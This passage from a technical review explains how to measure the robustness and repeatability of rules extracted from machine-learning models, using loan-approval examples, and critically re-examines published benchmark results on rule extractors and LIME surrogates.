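A flip is correct when the model's predicted class changes. For example, if the income of an applicant with a debt of 8 rises from 45 to 47, the model changes from refusal to approval, and an explanation that still predicted refusal would be wrong.

The model's reason for a decision can also change while the predicted class stays the same. Suppose another lender's model first approves anyone with an income above 50, then approves anyone else who has a guarantor. An applicant with a guarantor whose income slips from 51 to 49 is approved both times, first because of the income and then because of the guarantor. An explainer that reports how the model reached its decision has to change its rule. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely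 different features.

Neural networks can behave in a similar way. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on points arranged in circles. Some slightly altered inputs kept their class, but the network represented them internally much like inputs from the other class. They argue that explanations should differ wherever the model's behaviour does, so they compare the change in the explanation with changes in the model's internal representation or output, as well as in the input.

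Whether the rule should flip in the guarantor case depends on what the explanation is for. "IF guarantor THEN approve" is true of the model at both incomes, so an applicant who only wants to know what is enough for approval could get that rule both times. An auditor who wants to know which test the model applied needs the rule to change. Similarly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think it reasonable for an explanation used in debugging to include a model's unstable quirks. When the goal is to understand both the model and the phenomenon it predicts, they want explanations to be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so.

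A misplaced rule boundary is a fault for either purpose. For example, at a debt of 8, the rules predict different classes for incomes of 39 and 41, although the model's class and its reason stay the same. Querying the model at both points exposes the error, because if only the rules' class changes, the rules must disagree with the model on at least one of them. If the explanation changes but its predicted class doesn't, the auditor also needs to find out which features the model relies on at each point, for example by varying them one at a time.

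An applicant who is refused when a very similar applicant is accepted may see this as evidence that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that this inference is weak. Very similar applicants can legitimately get different decisions. For example, a lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise similar 18-year-old because they differ in legal capacity. Without such a reason, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and the mistake may be the other applicant's acceptance.

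### Smoother models and smoother explanations

Some instability comes from the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that if a model is too sensitive, a faithful explanation of it will be too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrated this on data with two features, using LIME and SHAP, an attribution method that averages each feature's effect over combinations of the other features. Both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs.

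How stable an explanation is also depends on the method that produces it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared explanations of X-ray classifiers before and after further training. The classifier with the most stable explanations under one method ranked second under another.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves a link between a model's smoothness and the stability of its explanations. A model is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. The paper's probabilistic version requires this for at least a fraction 1 − α of input pairs within a chosen distance of each other. The paper measures an explainer's stability by its astuteness, the fraction of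 such pairs whose explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs.

The link is easiest to see for methods that score a feature by removing it and recording how much the model's output changes. The score is

f(x) − f(x without the feature).

If the model always satisfies the Lipschitz limit, each of the two terms can change by at most Ls between inputs a distance s apart, so a feature's score can change by at most 2Ls. With d features, the list of scores can move a straight-line distance of at most 2√d × Ls, which is about 6.3Ls for ten features. If the model satisfies the limit only for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs, Khan and colleagues prove that astuteness is at least 1 − α at λ = 2√d × L. Their result for SHAP uses the same λ but may guarantee a smaller share, because SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with several features removed.

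They then trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on L, a weak limit or no limit. For all three explainers, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ with the strong limit than with no limit. Across their data sets, models and explainers, measured astuteness was at least as high as the theory guaranteed and often much higher, so the guarantee is loose.

Another approach is to smooth the explainer. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied C-LIME, a version of LIME without bins, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input and fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. With many samples, the surrogate's coefficients equal the model's slope averaged over the noise, which another method, SmoothGrad, computes directly. The explanation then changes gradually with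 the input, at a rate at most proportional to the model's steepest slope divided by σ.

For example, the slope of the model |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With noise of σ = 0.1, the averaged slope rises only from −0.16 to 0.16 as x goes from −0.02 to 0.02. More noise would make the explanation steadier but less local. Smoothing also makes the explanation less useful for recourse. At x = 0 the averaged slope is zero, so the explanation gives no direction for changing x, although moving either way would raise the output.

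These results apply to explanations made of numbers that can vary gradually, but not to explanations with hard thresholds. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME with bins would not be astute however smooth the model is, because its explanations can jump at the edge of a bin. Rules can jump at their thresholds in the same way. A smoother model may be easier to imitate, but that does not ensure that the rules' thresholds are in the right places.

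Smoothness can still help identify faulty flips. If an input's score is c above the cut-off and the model is Lipschitz with constant L, its predicted class cannot change within a distance of c/L. Suppose approval requires a score of 0.5, an applicant scores 0.8, and the score changes by at most 0.02 for each thousand of income. The model will approve the applicant after any income change of less than 15 thousand, so if the rules switch to refusal within that range, the flip is an error in the rules.

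## How is the robustness of extracted rules measured?

Every measure of robustness compares something before and after a change. Below, f is the model, g is the rule set, x is an input and x′ is a perturbed copy of x.

### Output robustness

To find the flip rate, perturb each test input at random, discard the copies on which the model's class changes, and count how often the rule set's class changes on the rest:

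flip rate = (copies with f(x′) = f(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x)) / (copies with f(x′) = f(x)).

This measure follows Vilone and Longo's definition of robustness. It requires a noise distribution and access to the model, but no true labels. In the loan example, the flip rate is 0.9 percent when each income changes by a random amount between −2 and 2 thousand and debts stay the same.

The worst-case flip rate is the share of inputs for which at least one change within a distance r flips the rules' prediction but not the model's. For income changes of at most 2 thousand, it is 3.8 percent. This rate counts nearly every applicant within 2 thousand of the rules' income threshold, whereas random changes move only about a quarter of them across the threshold.

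Finding the worst change requires a search, and random sampling works poorly when a flip requires several features to move together. Suppose an input misses ten conditions of a rule, each on a different feature, by 0.01, and uniform noise shifts each feature independently by up to 0.02 in either direction. A perturbed copy has a one in four chance of meeting any one condition, so only about one copy in a million meets all ten.

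Decision trees allow a better search. If no feature may change by more than r, the reachable inputs form a box around x. Each leaf of the tree also covers a box, so comparing the boxes feature by feature shows which leaves a change can reach. The evaluator must still find a point in one of those leaves where the model predicts the same class as at x. A search that queries the model at a limited number of points may miss such a point, so the measured rate may be too low.

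Both rates leave out cases where the model's predicted class changes and the rules' prediction should change too. With random income changes of up to 2 thousand, the model's predicted class changes for 1 percent of applicants, and the rules miss 93 percent of these changes. The model's and the rules' thresholds are usually further apart than the change in income, so few applicants cross both.

Discarding copies also affects the average, because inputs near the model's boundary lose more copies and so count for less if the evaluator pools the rest. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, avoids this by averaging over each input's copies first and then over inputs.

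### Explanation stability

To test explanation stability, the evaluator runs the explainer again on the perturbed input and compares the two explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio nearby:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

Here e(x) is the explanation written as a list of numbers, and L(x) estimates the local Lipschitz constant of the explainer. For a linear function, the ratio depends on the direction from x to x′ but not on the distance between them. The ratio can be arbitrarily large if the function has a jump.

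Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the measure because judging explanations by eye is subjective and impractical with many features. They still compared a linear classifier with a neural network by eye, without scoring either model. They calculated scores in separate experiments, including some on random forests, with ε = 0.1. For LIME and SHAP, they allowed only 40 evaluations per search because each one requires running the explainer again. They found no single value of L ideal for every application, so they used L only to compare methods.

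The ratio works poorly for rules with hard thresholds. Suppose the distance between two explanations is 0 if they are the same rule and 1 otherwise. If two inputs 0.001 apart get different rules, the ratio is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. At a gap of 0.0001 it is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. For any one input, L(x) is 1 divided by the distance to the nearest input with a different rule, or 0 if there is none within ε.

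This makes averages of L(x) unreliable. If inputs lie evenly on both sides of a threshold, the true average is infinite, and the average over a test sample depends mostly on the input closest to the threshold. Reporting the distances to the threshold is more informative. Astuteness, the share of nearby input pairs that stay within a chosen limit, also avoids the problem because an extreme pair counts no more than any other pair that exceeds the limit.

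Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is

max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

With the same distance between rules, max-sensitivity is 0 or 1 for each input. Its average is the share of inputs with a different rule somewhere within r. In the loan example, the explanation switches from rule 1 to rule 2 at a debt of 10. If debt can change by up to 1, average max-sensitivity is 10 percent, because a tenth of applicants have debts between 9 and 11. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by random sampling, which can again miss the worst change.

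### What counts as a different rule?

Treating any two rules as either identical or completely different is harsh. A common alternative compares only the features they use. *Explainability in action*, which evaluates explanations of models trained on healthcare data, adds noise to an input and calculates

1 − (features in both rules) / (features in at least one rule).

A score of 0 means that the rules use the same features, so the loan example's two rules score 0 even though they require different incomes.

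The same explanations can look more robust by one measure than by another. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* measured how attributions for a boosted-tree model changed under noise of 0.01. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, was 0.997 out of 1. But the five most important features before and after the noise had a median overlap of only 0.667, the score when one of the five is replaced. The attributions of the less important features may be close enough for a small change to reorder them.

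Some explainers are also random, so they can return different rules even when the input does not change. Amoukou and Brunel took 100 test records, made 50 noisy copies of each and counted the different rules that Anchors returned. On data about reoffending, the average was 10 rules per record. It was still 7 without noise, so much of the apparent sensitivity to the input came from Anchors' own sampling. A stability test should therefore start with repeated runs on the unchanged input.

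A different approach is to keep the original explanation and test it on similar cases. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, apply each input's local surrogate to its five nearest neighbours in the data and average the error:

instability = average of loss(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)), over inputs xᵢ and their neighbours xⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the surrogate fitted for xᵢ. For rules, the loss can be 0 if the rule predicts the model's class for a neighbour and 1 if it does not. The neighbours are real records, so the test avoids impossible inputs, though they may be far from xᵢ where data are sparse. The test also allows neighbours to have different explanations, as long as gᵢ predicts the model's output for all of them. A rule makes no prediction for a neighbour that fails its conditions, so the evaluator must decide whether to count such neighbours as errors or report them separately.

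### Why a constant rule scores perfectly

A rule can have the best possible robustness scores and still have low fidelity. For example, a single rule that refuses every loan applicant has a flip rate, Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity of zero, and repeating the extraction could return the same rule every time. But if the model refuses half of the applicants, the rule's fidelity is only 50 percent. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues note that an attribution that never changes has the best possible max-sensitivity, even if it is nonsense.

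They therefore pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, which tests whether an explanation predicts how the model's output changes. For an attribution φ(x) and a random change I to the input, infidelity is

average of [I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

The first term is the change the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual change in the model's output. Averaging over random changes makes the measure less dependent on any one reference input. In a small test, 16 people used explanations to guess whether an image classifier relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 88 percent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and between 47 and 53 percent with three others.

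A rule set has no φ(x), but a similar measure can compare its change in class directly with the model's:

average of [(g(x) − g(x′)) − (f(x) − f(x′))]², with approve = 1 and refuse = 0.

Which rules score better depends on the size of the change. With random income changes of up to 2 thousand, the loan rules score 0.019 and the constant rule scores 0.010, so the constant rule looks better. Both miss most or all of the changes in the model's class, but the loan rules also change class when the model doesn't. If each income is replaced by a random one from the population, the loan rules score 0.09 and the constant rule scores 0.47. Yeh and colleagues specify significant perturbations for infidelity and small ones for sensitivity.

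Infidelity compares changes in output, so it can also be zero when the rules and the model always disagree. At the new bank branch, the rules approve everyone and the model refuses everyone, so small input changes alter neither output and infidelity is zero. Ordinary fidelity is needed to detect the disagreement.

An explanation can be made both more stable and more faithful. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient explanations over noisy copies of each image, which reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Hard rules averaged in this way would no longer be hard rules.

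### Repeatability

Two overlap scores are common for comparing the rule sets R₁ and R₂ from repeated extractions:

Dice–Sørensen = 2 × (rules in both) / (rules in R₁ + rules in R₂)

Jaccard = (rules in both) / (rules in at least one).

Suppose one run returns rules {A, B, C, D} and another returns {A, B, E}. They share two rules, so Dice–Sørensen gives 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57 and Jaccard gives 2 / 5 = 0.40. Because the two formulas give different scores for the same runs, scores are comparable only if they use the same formula. With more than two runs, researchers usually average the scores over all pairs.

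The choice between these formulas rarely changes which method looks best. For any pair of rule sets, Jaccard equals D / (2 − D), where D is the Dice–Sørensen score, so both rank pairs in the same order. In *MOSS*, Liu and Mazumder (2025) ranked seven rule-learning methods on 30 data sets using these two scores and two others, and no method's average rank changed by more than 0.3 across the four scores.

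Overlap can also arise by chance. Two runs that each pick 10 rules at random from the same 20 candidates share 5 on average, which gives an average Dice–Sørensen score of 0.5. With 1,000 candidates, the average score would be 0.01. A method that considers few candidates can therefore look repeatable without selecting rules consistently.

Exact matching treats "age > 40" and "age > 41" as unrelated, although they differ only for people aged over 40 and up to 41. Rounding the thresholds before comparing them helps, but two close values can still round to different numbers.

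Another option is to compare only the features in the rules and ignore the thresholds. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* extracts rules several times and calculates the Jaccard overlap between the features used each time. It calls this syntactic stability, as opposed to semantic stability, which concerns the predictions. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses the same measure for local rules, running each explainer ten times on the same input.

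Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compare how two trees divide up the same evaluation data. They use the Rand index, which takes every pair of inputs and checks whether the trees agree on putting them in the same leaf or in different leaves:

Rand index = (pairs together in both trees + pairs apart in both trees) / (all pairs).

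Suppose a threshold moves from age 40 to age 41, and 2 out of 100 people switch sides. The trees disagree only on pairs containing one of those 2 people and one of the other 98, or 196 of the 4,950 pairs. The Rand index is 0.96, but the exact overlap is zero.

The Rand index tends to rise with the number of leaves, because both trees then put most pairs of data points in different leaves. Two unrelated trees agree on half of all pairs if each has 2 equally sized leaves, and on about 90 percent if each has 20. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves, and report separately how much that number varies between runs.

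The bank's two extractions from the first section, one splitting first on debt and the other on income, show how much these measures can differ.

| What the bank compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact rules (Dice–Sørensen or Jaccard) | 0 |
| Features used in the rule set (Jaccard) | 1 |
| Division into leaves (Rand index) | 0.76 |
| Class given to each applicant | 100% agreement |

All of these scores are correct. Both extractions give the bank the same decisions, which is enough if that is all it wants. If it plans to publish the rules as its reasons for those decisions, the first row matters more.

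### Perturbed fidelity

Perturbed fidelity applies the ordinary fidelity formula to changed inputs:

perturbed fidelity = (copies with g(x′) = f(x′)) / (all copies)

drop = fidelity on the original inputs − perturbed fidelity.

The evaluator must query the model again on each perturbed input x′. Comparing the class the rules assign to x′ with the class the model assigned to the original input would penalise rules that correctly follow a change in the model's output.

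The drop in fidelity can be zero even when some individual predictions become wrong. Random income changes of up to 2 thousand leave the loan rules' fidelity at 95 percent because new errors and corrections cancel out. A stricter measure, worst-case fidelity, is the share of inputs for which the rules and the model agree at every point within distance r. For income changes of up to 2 thousand, the loan rules' worst-case fidelity is 91 percent.

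To measure how much fidelity drops when the population shifts, the evaluator needs inputs from the new population, but not their true labels. Without those inputs, the evaluator can make a rough forecast by weighting the fidelity in each region by that region's new share of the population. If the share of loan applicants with incomes between 30 and 70 rose from 40 to 80 percent, fidelity would be 0.8 × 87.5 + 0.2 × 100 = 90 percent. The forecast assumes that applicants within each region remain similar, so it would fail for the new branch.

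### Choosing the perturbation

All of these scores except repeatability depend on which changes the evaluator tries. Raising the largest income change tested from 2 to 4 thousand nearly doubles the worst-case flip rate of the loan rules, from 3.8 to 7.2 percent. Published studies use very different amounts of noise. *Explainability in action* uses 0.01, while *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* uses four levels from 0.05 to 0.20, with five noisy copies per input. Their scores are therefore not comparable, even where they use comparable formulas. Testing several noise levels shows how quickly a method deteriorates.

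A noise level also means little without the scale of each feature. If ages are in years, noise of 0.01 is about four days, and almost no rule about age will flip. Dividing each numerical feature by its standard deviation puts features on a common scale, but it can change which threshold is nearest. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 44 and a debt of 9 stops satisfying rule 1 if income falls by 4 or debt rises by just over 1. The debt threshold is therefore closer in thousands, but the income threshold is closer in standard deviations, at 0.14 compared with 0.17. Where the perturbation represents real errors or deliberate changes, a separate limit for each feature makes more sense, such as the usual error in reported income.

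Measured robustness also depends on the distance formula. A limit of 0.1 on each of ten features allows a straight-line distance of up to 0.32, because all ten can change at once, so it is much looser than a limit of 0.1 on the straight-line distance itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined their measure with a straight-line limit but used a per-feature limit in their experiments because it made the search easier.

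Categorical features need their own kind of perturbation. *Explainability in action* adds the same noise to every column, including integer-coded categories, and acknowledges that this does not represent realistic differences between patients. If a feature is coded 0 or 1 and a rule splits at 0.5, noise of 0.01 will almost never move a value across the split, so the rule will look stable however the explainer handles that feature.

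*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of perturbing tables that have both numerical and categorical features. The simpler method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to standardised numerical features and gives each categorical feature a 5 percent chance of changing. Even this can be a large change when a table has many features. With ten categorical features, about 40 percent of perturbed copies have at least one different category.

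Their second method is meant to keep the copies realistic. It groups similar records into clusters of about ten and picks a real record to represent each cluster. To perturb an input, it finds the input's cluster, chooses one of the five nearest representatives of other clusters and moves each numerical feature about 5 percent of the way towards it. Each categorical feature has a 5 percent chance of taking the representative's value. Mixing two real records can still produce an impossible combination of values, but it cannot push a numerical feature outside the range of the data.

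For both methods, Vascotto and colleagues generate at least 100 copies of each input and keep only those that the model puts in the original class. They adjust the noise so that at least 95 percent of copies meet this condition on average. This keeps the changes small relative to the distance to the model's decision boundary, but a more sensitive model may be tested with less noise. Studies should therefore report the noise settings and the share of discarded copies with the score.

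Unrealistic copies can make a score too high or too low. Most of the noisy census records in Burger's experiment were impossible, usually because they had negative capital gains or losses. If a rule splits at a capital gain of zero, such noise will often flip it in ways that no real person's record could. If its threshold is far above zero, the impossible records may never reach it, and including them will make the rule look more stable than it is for people with gains near the threshold.

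Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures in their review came with a clear threshold for a good explanation. The bank could set its own threshold based on how it uses the rules. For example, if it knows how large errors in reported income usually are, it can calculate how many explanations those errors would change and decide whether that number is acceptable.

### Matching the measure to the question

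| Question | Measure | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do random errors flip the rules' class when the model's stays the same? | Flip rate | Realistic noise and model queries | Rare combinations of changes go unnoticed |
| Could someone cause such a flip deliberately? | Worst-case flip rate | A distance limit and a search | An incomplete search gives too low a rate |
| Do the rules follow changes in the model's class? | Share of missed changes, or infidelity | Model queries before and after each change | Infidelity can be zero even if the classes always differ |
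| Do similar inputs get the same rule? | Max-sensitivity | A distance between rules and repeated runs of the explainer | Randomness in the explainer can look like sensitivity to the input |
| How close is an input to getting a different rule? | Distance to the nearest such input | Thresholds, or a search | Rescaling a feature changes the answer |
| Does a local rule hold for similar real cases? | Loss on nearest neighbours | Enough nearby records | Neighbours may be far away or outside the rule |
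| Does another extraction return the same rules? | Dice–Sørensen or Jaccard overlap | Several extractions | Nearly equal thresholds count as different |
| Does another extraction group inputs in the same way? | Rand index | Several extractions and shared test data | Trees with many leaves score highly by chance |
| Do the rules still match the model on changed data? | Perturbed fidelity and its drop | Changed inputs and model queries | New errors and corrections can cancel out |

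## How robust have extracted rules proved to be on tabular data?

In an older benchmark, from 2021, Vilone and Longo measured fidelity and robustness on the same rule sets. They trained neural networks with two hidden layers on 15 public data sets of between 12,330 and 581,012 records, and chose one network per data set. They then ran five extraction methods on every network:

- C4.5Rule-PANE adds random inputs to the training data, labels everything with the network and fits rules using C4.5, a standard learning algorithm.
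- REFNE also adds random inputs, then looks for feature values that always go with one class. It tries single values first, then pairs, then triples, so no rule has more than three conditions.
- TREPAN grows a decision tree, here with a size limit of 15.
- RxREN drops features that the network can do without. For each remaining feature, it finds the range that goes with each class by looking at the cases the network gets wrong without that feature.
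- RxNCM works like RxREN but also uses the cases that the network gets right.

Vilone and Longo scored each rule set on eight metrics: coverage, accuracy, fidelity, robustness, number of rules, average rule length, overlap between rules, and the share of classes that the rules predict. For robustness, they added Gaussian noise to the inputs and checked whether the rules' output stayed the same. A score of 1 is best. The table gives averages over the 15 data sets, calculated from their results.

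| Extractor | Median number of rules | Average fidelity | Average robustness | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 2,885 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| TREPAN | 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| RxREN | 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| RxNCM | 2 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| REFNE | 8,467 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets but the highest robustness on only two, one of them a tie with TREPAN. RxREN had the highest average robustness, although its rules disagreed with the networks more than half the time.

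### High fidelity with low robustness, and the reverse

The averages hide much larger gaps on individual data sets.

| Data set | Extractor | Rules | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | REFNE | 53,695 | 0.986 | 0.093 |
| Skin | C4.5Rule-PANE | 460 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Person activity | C4.5Rule-PANE | 91,562 | 0.748 | 0.375 |
| Person activity | REFNE | 33,507 | 0.031 | 1.000 |
| Chess | REFNE | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

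On the Skin dataset, the network predicts from three colour values whether a sample comes from a face. REFNE and C4.5Rule-PANE explained the same network with almost the same fidelity, so the network alone cannot account for REFNE's low robustness.

If the noise left the network's classes unchanged, as the definition of robustness requires, REFNE's output changed on 90.7 percent of inputs while the network's did not. By the two-term bound, this share is at most the infidelity on the original inputs plus the infidelity on the noisy ones. Infidelity was 1.4 percent on the original inputs, so it must have been at least 89.3 percent on the noisy ones. Under this assumption, fidelity fell from 98.6 percent to at most 10.7 percent, counting inputs that no rule covers as disagreements. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test that would measure this fall directly.

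Vilone and Longo do not explain the result, but one possible cause is that the rules each cover very few records. The rules have two conditions on average. If every rule has two, an input can satisfy at most three rules, one for each pair of colours, so the average rule covers fewer than 14 of the 245,057 records. A little noise may push an input out of its rules and into a region that no rule covers. The number of rules alone does not explain the low score, since REFNE extracted 103,187 rules for data on forest cover and scored 1 there. Those data have 54 features, so an input may satisfy many rules at once and keep its class after leaving one of them.

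The C4.5Rule-PANE rules for Person activity, which predict what someone is doing from body sensors, have nearly 19 conditions each and cover fewer than two records on average. Long rules tend to have small margins, which may be why their robustness was low. But on Chess, the same method returned almost one rule per record, with 16 conditions each, and its robustness was 0.997. Chess positions are whole numbers, so small noise may never have pushed a value as far as a threshold.

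REFNE found no rules for Chess that met its minimum fidelity of 50 percent. An empty rule set, like a constant rule, gets a perfect robustness score of 1. REFNE also scored 1 on five other data sets, where its fidelity was at most 0.48, and at most 0.031 on three of them.

Fidelity is a poor guide to robustness in these results. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between fidelity and robustness across the 15 data sets is 0.53 for C4.5Rule-PANE but −0.60 for REFNE, which tended to be more robust on data sets where its fidelity was lower.

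### How reliable are the 2021 scores?

The article defines robustness as

[sum over all inputs of f(xₙ) − f(xₙ + δ)] / N,

where f is the model, δ the perturbation and N the number of inputs. This formula cannot have produced the published scores. The definition allows only perturbations that leave the model's prediction unchanged, so every term in the sum would be zero. If f stands for the rule set instead, rules that never change would score 0, the value that the table gives to the worst result. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out. The published scores make sense if they are the share of inputs on which the rules' output stayed the same, but this is an inference.

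Some scores are odd even on that reading. For data on a bank's marketing campaign, RxREN and RxNCM each returned two single-condition rules. According to the other metrics, every record satisfied both rules in each pair, and each pair predicted only one class, so each rule set gave every record the same output. Yet RxREN's robustness was 0.9999 and RxNCM's was 0. Such a rule set can change its output only if noise moves an input outside both rules. This could happen if the noise also altered category codes, because a condition that requires a code of exactly 1 fails at 1.01. The article gives neither the size of the noise nor its treatment of categories, so the cause is unclear.

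In Vilone and Longo's table, TREPAN's average robustness of 0.86 is below RxREN's 0.90 but above REFNE's 0.78 and RxNCM's 0.65. TREPAN also scored higher than RxNCM on 13 of the 15 data sets, and higher than REFNE and RxREN on nine each. These results do not support Vilone and Longo's remark that TREPAN seems less robust in general than the other three methods. They suggest that those methods produce small rule sets that cover large areas, and that small perturbations therefore have no noticeable effect, but REFNE usually returned thousands of rules.

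Vilone and Longo calculated rank correlations between all eight metrics, and only the one between fidelity and accuracy exceeded 0.66, their threshold for a strong correlation. This is unsurprising because rules that copy an accurate network are accurate too. Robustness had negative correlations with coverage and with the number of rules, but neither was strong. They had suspected that smaller rule sets would score worse on the other metrics, but rejected the idea for lack of evidence.

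They used the Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently ranked above others, running it once per data set and treating the eight metrics as repeated trials. Only the credit-card data gave a p-value below 5 percent (0.033), and REFNE ranked worst there. They concluded that no method was superior. By contrast, *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) reports that an earlier comparison with these metrics found C4.5Rule-PANE significantly better than the rest, followed by TREPAN.

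The methods can differ in fidelity and robustness even though none won overall. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity every time, but its rule sets were among the largest, which lowered its rank on other metrics. Vilone and Longo also ran a Friedman test on all data sets together and reported a statistic of −1414 with a p-value of 1. This result must contain an error, because the Friedman statistic is a multiple of a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Running the test on the published robustness scores alone, with the data sets as repetitions, gives a statistic of 8.7 and a p-value of about 0.07. TREPAN has the best average rank, but the evidence that the methods differ in robustness is weak.

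### Neural decision trees inside LIME

More recent studies mostly test whether the explanation changes, rather than whether the rules' output changes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree as surrogates inside LIME on eight tabular data sets. The model being explained was a neural network with four hidden layers.

A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree fitted to the samples around the input. The method then replaces each hard test, such as whether x is above a threshold t, with a gradual one, tanh(γ(x − t)), which rises from −1 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the thresholds and the values at the leaves so that the tree matches the model more closely. A large γ makes the tests almost hard, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set γ to 1.

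They measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate accounts for on samples around the input. For explanation stability, they compared each input's feature weights with those of its two nearest neighbours, using cosine similarity. For repeatability, they compared the weights from repeated runs on the same input. These are the averages over the eight data sets:

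| Surrogate | Fidelity (R²) | Explanation stability | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The neural tree was more faithful than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets, but its explanations were more stable on only five. On Californian house prices, it had the highest fidelity of the three surrogates (0.960) and the lowest explanation stability (0.794). On the diabetes data, it had both the highest fidelity (0.920) and the highest stability (0.978). When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each input with up to ten neighbours instead of two, similarity fell for every surrogate, and more sharply for the ordinary tree than for the neural one. They attribute the ordinary tree's sharper drop to its hard splits.

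They also prove that a neural tree's explanation changes continuously with the input, but only for one fixed surrogate, whose slope serves as the explanation. LIME fits a new surrogate for each input, so the proof does not rule out a jump between the explanations of two nearby inputs. The measured scores include the effect of this refitting.

The same tests included DLIME, a version of LIME that uses clusters of real records instead of random samples. DLIME had a perfect repeatability score of 1.000 on all eight data sets, but on each one its explanations differed more between neighbouring inputs than those of standard LIME. Removing randomness from an explainer therefore does not by itself make its explanations similar for nearby inputs.

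All of these scores compare feature weights, even when the surrogate is a tree, so they are little evidence of whether the rules' thresholds are stable.

### Comparing the rules of neighbouring inputs

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues compared rules directly in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), using boosted-tree models on 18 real data sets. For each test input, they searched its nearest neighbours with the same predicted class for the one whose rule was least similar to the input's own. They repeated this for groups of 1 to 20 neighbours and averaged the results.

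Their similarity score gives partial credit for thresholds that are close. If two rules limit the same feature on the same side, at l and l′, that limit contributes

1 / (1 + (l − l′)²).

Thresholds half a standard deviation apart therefore contribute 0.8, and a limit that appears in only one of the rules contributes 0. Identical rules score 1.

| Method | Rule similarity between neighbours |
|---|---|
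| Anchors | 0.22 |
| LORE, which fits trees to samples around each input | 0.23 |
| One global decision tree | 0.44 |
| ILLUME, the method that Piaggesi and colleagues propose | 0.51 |
| One global tree on linear combinations of features | 0.67 |

The global tree gave neighbours more similar rules than either local method did in 30 of the 36 detailed comparisons, which covered two kinds of boosted-tree model on each data set. This is consistent with local methods losing stability by choosing a rule separately for each input. Neighbours in the same leaf of a global tree get exactly the same rule.

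High fidelity did not guarantee similar rules here either. For one of the two kinds of model, the global tree agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of cases in fetal heart monitoring data, and rule similarity was 0.88. On a phone company's customer data, agreement was 99.0 percent, but similarity was 0.36. On data from an AIDS drug trial, agreement was 95.1 percent and similarity was 0.10.

Rules can score low even when their predicted class stays the same or the input changes substantially. The sonar data, for example, contain only 208 records, so 20 neighbours are almost a tenth of them, and some may be far from the input.

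The two highest-scoring methods in the table produce feature ranges that can look stable but, unlike a path through an ordinary tree, do not guarantee the prediction. ILLUME trains a network that gives each input its own linear combinations of the features, then fits a single tree to those combinations. To make the tree's conditions readable, it converts them into a range for each original feature, assuming the other features do not change. If two features change at once, the input can violate the original condition even though each feature stays within its range. The tree on linear combinations, which uses the same combinations for every input, has this problem too.

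Piaggesi and colleagues also report the best result for each metric across many settings. The setting with the most stable rules did not always do best on their faithfulness test, so a user might not get both of these best results from one explainer.

### Which results are comparable?

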